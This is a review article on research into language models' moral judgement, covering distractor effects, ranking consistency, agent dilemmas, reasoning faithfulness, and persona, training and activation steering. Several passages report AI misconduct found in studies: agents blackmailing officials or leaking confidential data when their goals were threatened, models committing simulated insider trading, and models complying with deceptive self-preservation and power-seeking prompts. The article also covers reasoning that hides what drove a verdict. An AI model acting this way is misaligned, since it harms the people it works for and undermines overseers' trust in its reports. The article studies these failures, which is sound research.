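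In the clear cases, adding an unpleasant text lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, by an average of more than 30 percentage points. This is the largest effect and the source of the "over 30%" in the paper's abstract. Pleasant and neutral texts also lowered that model's score, so part of the drop came from adding any text at all. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant texts with neutral ones, the largest average difference was a little over 10 points.

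GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study and now superseded, was steadier. Unpleasant texts made it less likely to follow the rule in the clear cases, but had no significant effect on how it judged other people's conduct in 500 everyday situations and 250 disputes from Reddit. By contrast, the rate at which Qwen3 4B called everyday actions wrong rose by more than 20 points. On this evidence, irrelevant emotion is a serious problem for small models, but its effect on the largest current models is unknown.

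Changing the form of the question can also matter. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on the same dilemmas. It is the source of Dolan's report that models lean towards inaction, and towards answering "no", more than people do. The first part of the study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all long superseded, either gave advice or answered as a participant would. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

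In a second experiment, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues replicated the bias towards inaction and found the bias towards answering "no" in every model except GPT-4o. If a nurse had seen a colleague steal medicine, such a model might answer "no" both when she asked whether to report him and when she asked whether to keep quiet. A coder who saw only one of these exchanges could label the model loyal or disloyal, depending on which question the nurse had asked.

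### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

A moral foundations profile implies that a model gives some concerns more weight than others. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any such ranking could account for models' choices. A ranking requires *transitivity*. If betraying a friend is worse than cheating, and cheating is worse than defying a parent, then betraying the friend must be worse than defying the parent. If a model makes the first two judgements but picks defying the parent as worse than betraying the friend, its choices form a circle that no ranking can produce.

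Between January and April 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning switched off. They used the same collection of vignettes as Kirgis and took one violation for each of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the model had to reply with only the number of the situation that was morally worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. They could read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they did not need repeated samples.

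They compared each set with three standards. The loosest requires a single ranking that the model favours at least half the time on every pair, and a stricter version requires at least 90%. The remaining standard allows the model to switch between several rankings, provided that each is transitive. It puts a limit on every three principles x, y and z, where P(x, y) is the probability of judging a violation of x worse than a violation of y:

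P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

If a model always calls betrayal worse than cheating and cheating worse than defiance, it must also always call betrayal worse than defiance. If it does so only half the time, the left side is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and no mixture of rankings fits. (With seven principles, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers tested all 5,040 possible rankings by computer.)

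| Standard | All five models | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, at least 50% on every pair | 36 of 60 sets | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| One ranking, at least 90% on every pair | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The choices are far from random. Here, 60% of sets formed a consistent ranking, compared with the 0.24% or so expected if a model picked the winner of each pair by tossing a coin. But when Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two situations, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical care first with one order and second to last with the other, and most of the remaining principles were also reversed. A model could produce that reversal without any moral weighing if it tended to choose whichever situation came first.

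Averaging hid this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Which violation is worse? | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care rather than fairness | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Fairness rather than loyalty | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Loyalty rather than care | 60% | 10% | 35% |

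The choices in set 1 are circular, yet the average ranks care above fairness and fairness above loyalty. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets used to calculate it. Most moral profiles are averages of this kind, including many of the foundation scores described earlier, so a profile with a clear ranking doesn't show that the model applied that ranking in any particular case.

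The averaged ranking may reflect how severe the violations are rather than how much weight a model gives each principle. Human raters judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation at every level. In one set, the care violation is a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, and the loyalty violation is a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for the rival team. A model could rank care above loyalty here only because running over the squirrel is worse.

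### Agents under pressure to decide

Agents, models with software tools for carrying out tasks, sometimes have to act where a chatbot that only discusses dilemmas can hedge. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a question about data policy directly or send the user to a web page.

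The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of stakes, such as a leak that is contained or one that would reach a school. They ran each combination 100 times. They also wrote versions with a clear answer, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority agreed. This took 10,500 runs per model. They scored four properties:

- *Stability*: the model should act the same way under every paraphrase. A score of 1 means no difference between paraphrases.
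- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the rate at which the model acts may rise, fall or stay level, but it should not zigzag.
- *Decisiveness*: the model should nearly always act or nearly always hold back at a given level. The score is 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rate of acting, so a rate of 50% at every level scores 0.
- *Pareto viability*: the model should choose the option that everyone prefers when there is one. The score is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices.

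The overall score multiplies the four and takes the fourth root, so a zero on any one of them gives zero overall. These are five of the nine models, some of which already have successors:

| Model | Chemical leak | Financial company | Upgrade | Largest gap between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
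| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The last column shows that, at one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one paraphrase and almost never under another. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one comparison. These are worst cases, since each figure is the largest gap from 15 comparisons, but a company that tested only one wording would not know whether the result was typical of the model.

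The scores also show that results transfer poorly from one question to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly perfectly on the leak and close to the bottom on the data-policy question. A coder who saw only its responses to the leak could reasonably credit the model with a settled principle.

Some of the variation looks systematic. Monotonicity was below 0.9 in only 5 of 27 cases, so models usually responded to rising stakes in one direction or not at all. In the upgrade scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale 96% of the time when it would cost the customer almost nothing and 2% of the time when it would take half their pension.

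The decisiveness score is harder to interpret because Libert and colleagues calculate it after averaging over the paraphrases. A model that always acts under two wordings and never under the other three has an average rate of 40% and scores 0.04, although it is perfectly predictable under each wording. Libert and colleagues conclude that six of the nine models gave opposite verdicts to "the same prompt" about half the time in the financial scenario. This doesn't follow from the low scores, because the models may have been reacting to the wording rather than choosing at random.

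A model can also score high without good judgement. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 and nearly always disclosed the policy, even when the legal team had found errors in the documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models on such a score could reward rigid rule-following, and that three scenarios are a small sample. Their claim that alignment cannot meaningfully apply to current agents is too strong for a sample that small, but their narrower finding that none of the nine models met all four conditions in all three jobs is well supported.

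Temperature can also change a model's choices. In a separate test, Libert and colleagues gave seven models a scenario that tempts an agent into insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting. Some models are therefore very stable on some questions, though developers have reason to train them carefully on insider trading.

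### Endorsing a value and applying it

A model can be consistent within a questionnaire and within a set of cases, but still give answers in one that conflict with its answers in the other. According to Kirgis, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested for this in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) by comparing models' general answers on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their judgements of particular acts in the vignettes, and found significant inconsistencies. Wasson and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that the values models report do not predict their judgements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "moral hypocrisy" as a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgements.

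"Hypocrisy" is a harsh word for a gap between a model's questionnaire scores and its ratings of how wrong specific acts are. A model could rate loyalty as important and still think that an employee who jokes about his company's bad year has done nothing serious. Agreement bias could also widen the gap, because it raises questionnaire scores but need not affect ratings of wrongness. A fairer comparison would rank the moral foundations within each instrument, check whether the two rankings match, and use the gap between the same rankings in people as a baseline.

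Kirgis found better agreement between models' ratings and the comments explaining them. Models from different developers differed in similar ways in their ratings and in the moral language of their comments. But each model wrote its comment after its rating, so the comment could simply have followed from the rating.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with the advice it gives. The model reads a user's situation and marks each of ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory as something to encourage (+1), treat neutrally (0) or discourage (−1). It then replies to the user twice, once immediately and once after writing four steps of reasoning. Suppose a user is thinking of giving up a promotion to look after her father. If a model marks benevolence +1 and achievement 0 but advises her only on protecting her career, it has not applied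 its stated values. Comparing the two replies tests whether reasoning first brings the advice closer to those values. The paper's subtitle, *When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions*, indicates that it does not.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests 14 models on tasks where they act instead of giving advice, with 4,335 conflicts between values across 394 simulated environments. Four of the models also received identical items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the same model often had a very different value profile in the two formats. A multiple-choice profile is therefore a poor guide to how a model acts as an agent. The comparison doesn't establish that the agent's choices better reflect the model's values, and those choices also depend on the software that gives the model its tools.

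A better-known example is an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models from several developers harmless business goals in a fictional company, with access to email and sensitive information, and then threatened those goals, for instance by having the company change direction. Models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors in some runs. According to the survey, these models do well on ordinary tests of moral judgement. A model that condemns blackmail in an essay may therefore still commit it in a simulation.

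The blackmail does not show that the model secretly approves of it. According to Libert and colleagues, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected the rate of blackmail more than removing its explicit conflict of goals did. If so, the blackmail is weak evidence for the same reason the essay was, because a change of wording with no moral content can alter it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

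None of this shows whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, a property called faithfulness. Researchers usually test it by asking a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. Researchers then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If the model argues for B on its merits and never mentions the professor, its reasoning has probably left out something that affected the answer.

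Suppose a researcher adds a cue suggesting an answer to each of 100 questions, and the model switches to the suggested answer in 40. If its reasoning mentions the cue in 12 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. But answers vary between samples, so some switches would have happened without the cue. If repeating the questions without it produces eight switches to the same answers, the cue caused only about 32 of the 40, and the researcher should not expect the reasoning for the other eight to mention it.

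Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 on models that reasoned step by step, and Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Kasat and colleagues cite such work as evidence that a chain of thought may not show how a model reaches its answer. They add that if a fluent justification can have no causal connection to the verdict, assigning it a Kohlberg stage may not measure what the researcher intends.

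Failing a hint test shows that a model's account of its reasons was incomplete, but the reasons it wrote may still have affected its choice. If the model was already close to choosing B, those reasons may have influenced it more than the professor's opinion did, even if it wouldn't have chosen B without that opinion.

Moral questions need a different kind of cue from factual ones. If the cue is that an ethics committee has advised Heinz not to steal, a model might reasonably give the advice some weight, and deferring to it would be a moral position. A better cue is one that nobody could defend as a moral reason, such as an unpleasant smell, the order of the options or the labels that Oh and Demberg changed. If a cue like this reverses the model's verdict and the model's answer mentions only rights and consequences, the answer has left out a cause of the verdict.

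The consistency studies therefore supply half of a faithfulness test on moral questions. They show that irrelevant features can change verdicts, but most measured only the choices. In their main test, Shaw and colleagues limited answers to three tokens, too few for reasoning. Wasson and colleagues read the first token, and Libert and colleagues had software detect which action the agent took. The Reddit part of the distractor study comes closer to a full test, because the models wrote a short explanation with each verdict, and Shaw and colleagues used a classifier to label the moral foundations in it. If the verdict changed after an unpleasant text while the explanation cited only the merits of the dispute, the explanation would have failed the test.

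Another approach is to check when the verdict appears. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* codes reasoning about personal conflicts for "early commitment". An LLM judge ignores the opening summary of the story, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and checks the first third for a verdict given before the model has considered the other side. Loaded words such as "selfish" and rhetorical questions that presuppose blame also count.

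The order in which a model gives its verdict and its reasons is weak evidence of whether the reasons produced the verdict. An early verdict suggests that the later reasons defend a conclusion the model has already reached, but many careful writers also state their conclusion first. A model can also write three balanced paragraphs before giving a verdict that was fixed from the start. Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening, for example by deleting or reversing a reason in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If the verdict stays the same whatever the written reasoning contains, that reasoning probably did not produce it.

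However, there is some evidence that writing out the reasoning can change a model's verdict. Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to elaborate before answering can reach different conclusions from those implied by their first token. Samway and colleagues found a similar difference between asking for reasons before a decision and asking for them afterward. These results don't show that a particular rationale was responsible, because the extra text changes many things at once.

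### How people compare

People would fail some of these tests too. In experiments that Shaw and colleagues review, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Some philosophers and psychologists, known as situationists, conclude that stable character traits explain much less of human behaviour than most people assume. Their critics dispute the experiments, or argue that a trait can be real and still depend on the situation. Other studies find that people's moral judgements change with the order of the cases and the wording of the question.

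People also rationalise. If Haidt is right that moral reasoning mostly follows intuition, a person's explanation of a verdict may be no more faithful than that of a chatbot that doesn't mention the hint it used. Requiring perfect consistency and full self-knowledge before attributing values to a model would therefore imply that people don't have values either.

How far this defends the models depends on the failure. People share the bias towards inaction, but the participants tested by Cheung and colleagues did not share the bias towards answering "no". People also do better on transitivity, since a recent study cited by Wasson and colleagues found that human moral judgements satisfy transitive models of choice. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are generally more sensitive than people to wording and order. Libert and colleagues had no human participants, so nobody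 knows how much people's decisions would change across the same five paraphrases.

Whether a pattern of moral judgements is inconsistent can depend on the ethical theory used to assess it. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5, like 30 human participants, were more willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal cases than in personal ones such as the footbridge case. An act utilitarian would call this inconsistent, but many deontologists would not.

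### When an answer should change

The footbridge case shows that a consistency test can't be morally neutral, because the researcher has to decide which changes to a dilemma should leave the verdict the same. New labels for the options clearly shouldn't change it, so a verdict that shifts with the labels is sound evidence of inconsistency. Whether other changes should matter is debatable, and a model that ignored all of them would make worse moral judgements.

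In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added context made nearly all the models more willing to break a rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Details about consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotional details and then details about relationships. A shift of that size seems reasonable when the new detail is that breaking the rule would prevent harm. Counting it as instability would penalise the models for taking the facts into account. The same applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stopped recommending the upgrade as the price rose.

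Zhu and Lazar similarly complain that sceptical studies often use poor elicitation methods and then blame the model for the result. When they compared lists of considerations written by models and by philosophers, the models' lists had 2.26 times as many unique points, even on cases chosen to favour the philosophers. Models therefore know a great deal about what matters in a dilemma. But Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a sound answer. A model could list every relevant consideration and still choose between the options based on their order.

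Many of the failures above also come from forced choices. A user who asks about the nurse and her colleague would normally get several paragraphs, perhaps with a question about what the nurse saw, and the habit of answering "no" might never appear. The open answers collected by Nokhiz and colleagues contained fewer contradictions than the paper's headline suggests. Part of that consistency has little value, however, because an answer of "it depends" is hard to contradict but gives the nurse little help.

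A forced choice is closer to ordinary use for agents. A program monitoring a chemical plant either enters the code or waits, and waiting also has consequences. Libert and colleagues chose single decisions under time pressure for this reason, and argue that real deployments would add more variation in wording than their five paraphrases did. However, each scenario scripts the events leading to one decision, whereas a working agent might have gathered more information or called a manager earlier.

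It is also unclear how much reasoning would help. Wasson and colleagues switched it off because they needed first-token probabilities. They could repeat the test with reasoning switched on, presenting each pair in both orders and sampling several times. If the rankings then stopped changing with the order, much of the instability would have come from answering without reasoning. If they kept changing, the researchers could use the written reasons to check whether the model had justified each verdict with a different principle.

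## Changing the moral profile by prompting, training and steering

Incidental details of a prompt, such as the order of options or a mention of a foul smell, can change a model's answers. Researchers also change them deliberately by telling the model what moral outlook to take, training it further, or altering its internal activity while it answers. How much a moral profile can show about a model depends partly on how easily the profile changes and what else changes with it.

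### Giving a model a moral outlook

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a set of moral-questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one value, such as care or utilitarianism. Each model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, both on a scale from −10 to 10.

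In one version, the prompt presented the moral answers as the model's own. In another, it attributed them to someone else, and the model predicted that person's political views. In a third, the model played a political strategist choosing the positions most likely to attract a voter with those morals. The table shows the average difference in political position between endorsing a value and rejecting it. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

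| Value | Own view: economic | Own view: social | Strategist: economic | Strategist: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | −1.47 | −1.65 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.39 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −8.44 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.91 | 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 3.64 | 9.28 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 1.15 | 7.09 |

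Telling the models to endorse or reject a moral foundation changed their answers in the directions that research on people would predict. But the figures compare endorsement with rejection, so they don't show how far either instruction moved a model from its usual answers. If a model already answers like a caring person, telling it to endorse care might change little, and nearly all of the difference might come from telling it to reject care.

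Almost every shift was larger for the strategist, who has no reason to share the voter's morals. The strategist's shifts reflect what the model has learned about which moral and political views go together. The same knowledge could explain the first-person shifts, which may be smaller because the model tends to stay close to its usual answers. Yuan, Ma and colleagues warn against treating the political positions as beliefs.

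Some values were also harder to assign than others. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how far the models' brief reasons rested on their assigned value. In the first-person version, care averaged 4.36 and deontology only 2.12, so models assigned deontology often gave reasons that had little to do with it. The effect of a deontological persona also depends on how the researcher describes deontology. When the researchers replaced the questionnaire with a one-sentence statement that the model strongly endorsed or rejected deontology, the social shift changed from −0.68 to +0.89.

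### A Norwegian respondent

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six small open models the questionnaire in Norwegian and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Only Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B reliably passed the two attention checks. The other three scored close to the human averages, but only because they gave every item nearly the same rating.

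One persona described someone who cares above all about suffering and fair treatment, and another described someone who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. Andersen and Dichas measured how far the individualizing and binding averages each moved between these personas and added the two shifts. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma, 21.9 for Qwen3 14B and 20.0 for Qwen3 8B. Each foundation is scored from 6 to 36, so the largest possible total is 60, and a few sentences of prompting moved Gemma more than half that distance.

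A more neutral persona, which did not mention the foundations, described a randomly chosen adult from a Nordic welfare state with a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each model's scores were from the Norwegian averages, allowing for how the scores vary together in people. The persona reduced this distance from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3 14B.

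This may show that the models know something about Norwegian morality, but the word "moderate" could have caused much of the effect. Gemma's usual care score was 33.0, compared with 26.7 for Norwegians, so any instruction to be moderate would probably have brought it closer. Testing an equally moderate persona from another country would help to separate the two explanations. Merely reversing the numbers on the rating scale also cut Gemma's distance from 5.42 to 2.80, about as large a proportional change as the persona produced.

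The persona had a different effect on Qwen3 8B. When the scale was reversed, the persona raised the model's chance of passing the attention check from about 30% to about 98%. Without the persona, the model's answers to the reversed questionnaire were not a usable measure of any moral outlook, so there was no coherent profile for the persona to change.

### Prompting for a Kohlberg stage

Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, wrote prompts for different Kohlberg stages and used the Defining Issues Test to check that the models' answers matched the intended stages. They then gave the models the MMLU knowledge test. The prompts changed both the models' answers and their internal representations, and prompts for higher stages were often associated with better performance.

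The result helps interpret the finding by Kasat and colleagues that models responded almost entirely at the two highest stages under three ordinary prompts, none of which asked for a particular stage. If a model can also answer at a lower stage on request, its high stage is a default and not the only kind of reasoning it can produce.

Passing the check mainly shows that the models followed the prompts, since describing a stage to a model also helps it recognise that stage's considerations on the test. The improvement on MMLU is harder to attribute to morality, because a prompt about impartial principles may encourage more careful thinking in general. A comparison with an equally detailed prompt about careful thinking, with no moral content, would help test this.

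These experiments suggest that many moral profiles are roles a model can adopt, but they do not show that its default profile is equally superficial. The students who raised their scores on the Defining Issues Test by answering as radicals could still have had sincere views of their own. Because prompts can change a model's profile, a profile measured without a company's system prompt may be a poor guide to the company's product.

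### Training a model towards stage 6

Training changes a model's parameters, so its effects can last after the prompt is removed. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, presented in January 2026, Endo tried to move models to Kohlberg's highest stage. GPT-4o generated 50 dilemmas, and each model gave its usual response. The training set paired each dilemma with an expert-approved answer, rewritten to appeal to universal principles. Endo first trained the models to produce the rewritten answers, then used direct preference optimization to favour these answers over the original ones.

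Two experts scored the models' responses to 20 new dilemmas. The models also received 40 prompts in which they played a character allowed to deceive people to preserve itself or gain power. Reviewers counted a response as deceptive if it complied by planning deception or manipulation, and as non-deceptive if it refused or turned the request towards something ethical.

| Model | Stage before training | Stage after | Deceptive responses after |
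|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

Every model's stage rose. GPT-4o's deception rate fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The Llama models' rates remained high, while the Qwen3 models' rates rose, from 22.5% for the 32B model and from 40% for the 0.6B model. Endo calls these three patterns success, resistance and a perverse effect, and claims that Qwen3 had learned to use ethical language to justify deception.

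The perverse effect is uncertain. Qwen3 32B gave six more deceptive responses out of 40, an increase that is not statistically significant (p = 0.22). In the main example, the model answers a request to maximize its power by proposing to promote ethical AI and collaborate with humans. The quoted passage is high-minded but not obviously deceptive. Even GPT-4o's improvement in English falls just short of conventional significance on the same test (p is about 0.06), though its improvement in Japanese is much clearer.

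Endo favours depth of training as the explanation for the differences. GPT-4o was trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Endo infers changes all the model's parameters. The Llama and Qwen models were trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. But GPT-4o had also generated the stage 6 answers, so it was learning from text much like its own. Endo acknowledges both problems, and separating them would require training every model the same way.

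The rise in stage is the firmer result. After training on only 50 dilemmas, even the tiny Qwen3 0.6B scored 5.8 out of 6. Principled language is evidently easy to teach, and a model can use it while still complying with deceptive requests at a high rate, as the Llama models did. This supports the part of the ventriloquism hypothesis that concerns style. Samway and colleagues had already found that ordinary preference training could shift the balance of reasons a model gives, but Endo's experiment targeted a stage directly.

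The experiment has no comparison group trained on 50 answers of another kind, so GPT-4o's fall in deception may not depend on stage 6 principles. Examples of polite refusals might have had the same effect. Human experts placed GPT-4o slightly below stage 5 before the training. That is lower than the LLM judge placed any model in the study by Kasat and colleagues, though the dilemmas differed.

### Finding a direction inside a model

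Steering changes how a model represents text internally while it runs, leaving the prompt and the parameters unchanged. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, then add more of that pattern.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and another 200 or so about breaches of social convention. To find a direction for care, the researchers record the activation at the end of each scenario and compare averages:

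direction = average for care scenarios − average for comparison scenarios

They then scale the direction to a standard length and add it to the activation at one layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers. If the average activation were (2.0, 1.0) for care scenarios and (0.5, 1.0) for the others, the difference would be (1.5, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering an activation of (1.2, 0.8) with a strength of 0.4 would change it to (1.6, 0.8). A negative strength would lower the first number instead. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

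A direction built from written scenarios might capture something about how those scenarios were written, so the researchers measured how strongly human-labelled Reddit posts aligned with each direction. In all seven models tested before post-training, the directions for all five foundations distinguished relevant posts from comparison posts, but the weakest separation was slight. The paper reports only that every direction picked the relevant post from a pair more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

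Post-training strengthened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B. This supports the view of Neuman and colleagues that models acquire moral concepts in pre-training and post-training adjusts them, though this evidence concerns internal representations, not the reasons the models write.

### Steering the moral foundations

The researchers steered 14 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, half of which had been post-trained. They measured the effect from the probabilities the models gave to each rating on the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the intended foundation rose steadily with steering strength and fell when the strength was negative.

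That success rate is partly due to how the researchers chose layers. For each combination, they tried every layer and kept the one with the strongest response among those that passed their test for a steady effect. The result shows that nearly every combination had at least one suitable layer, not that steering works at every layer. Running the same search with random directions would show how much this selection contributes to the success rate.

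The effects are also modest. At the highest strength in the main experiment, the added direction is a fifth as large as a typical activation at the layer. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope of 1.42 implies a change of about 0.28 points on a five-point scale at that strength. For Mistral 7B, the change is about 0.52 points. Accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested, but doubling the strength lowered it by up to 5.2 points.

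A direction could raise a care score simply by making the model agree with more statements. Steering also changed answers to a separate values questionnaire and a question about political ideology, which is some evidence against this explanation. Steering models towards the binding foundations made their political answers more conservative, as the same foundations would predict in people. A tendency to agree with statements would not explain a shift on a scale from liberal to conservative.

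The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. Llama 3.1 8B had separate care-related features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did more damage in one model, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduced MMLU accuracy by about 3.4 points.

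Andersen and Dichas had much less success with their Norwegian questionnaire. They took each direction from a single pair of contrasting sentences and added it at layer 15 in every model. These are the results for Gemma when they steered it along a line from betrayal to loyalty:

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
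| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the authority score more than the loyalty score. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered the loyalty score but raised it by a point. It also brought Gemma's profile to a distance of 1.87 from the Norwegian average, closer than the Norwegian persona had. This was probably because it flattened the profile by lowering the unusually high scores for care and fairness. A closer match with people's scores is therefore not enough to show that a model's moral outlook has become more human.

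Qwen3 14B rated everything near the bottom of the scale when steered with directions meant to separate the individualizing and binding foundations. A direction taken from a single pair of sentences may reflect differences in tone or topic as well as moral content, whereas averaging over hundreds of scenarios cancels out much of this. Andersen and Dichas also used the same layer and strength for every model, although a strength that slightly changes one model's answers can severely disrupt another's. Their failure to separate the foundations is mainly evidence about the method, and the foundations may still have separate directions in these models.

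### Steering between two ethical theories

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steered three older chatbots toward either utilitarianism or deontology. They looked for layers where utilitarian and deontological reasoning depended on the same attention heads, which carry information between words, but on different units in the next stage of processing. They then blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units associated only with the unwanted theory.

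The models responded to 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with answers that began "From a" and continued with the name of a theory. The researchers measured the probability of each name at that point:

utilitarian score = p(utilitarianism) / [p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)]

| Model | No steering | Towards utilitarianism | Towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
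| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Llama 2 and Yi shifted substantially in both directions. Vicuna became less utilitarian when the researchers steered it towards utilitarianism, but the paper describes this only as a milder response.

A finer method lets the user choose a mixture of the theories. It uses one direction for each theory and measures how far the activation extends along each. At every step, it makes the smallest change that satisfies:

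deontological measurement − utilitarian measurement = log(deontological weight / utilitarian weight)

For equal weights the logarithm is 0, so the two measurements must match. For a 70% utilitarian mixture, it is log(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.85, so the utilitarian measurement must be larger by 0.85. Llama 2's average score stayed within five points of the target at all 11 settings tested. Stating the desired weights in the prompt worked much less well. Steering mostly didn't affect other abilities, though Vicuna and Yi lost noticeable accuracy when steered almost entirely towards deontology.

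This is precise control over the name of a theory, but Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci did not measure whether the verdicts changed. Their choice of units also makes steering more likely to succeed on their test. For each theory, they chose the units most closely aligned with the first token of its name ("utilitarianism" or "deontology"), then used the probability of that same token as the score. Steering could therefore affect the word more than the moral reasoning.

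People also judged that the justification after the theory's name matched the theory in 81% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. This is reassuring about the quality of the text but does not settle the matter, because once a model has written "From a deontological perspective", it will tend to continue with duties and rules, whatever caused it to produce that word. A stronger test would leave out the names of the theories and compare verdicts on dilemmas such as the crying baby.

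### A concept and a commitment

Steering can show that something inside a model can cause its ratings to change, which labels on its text cannot show. Researchers demonstrate this when they add a loyalty direction and the model rates loyalty higher. If the effect carries over to other questionnaires, the direction probably captures a fairly general representation of loyalty and not just an association with a few test items.

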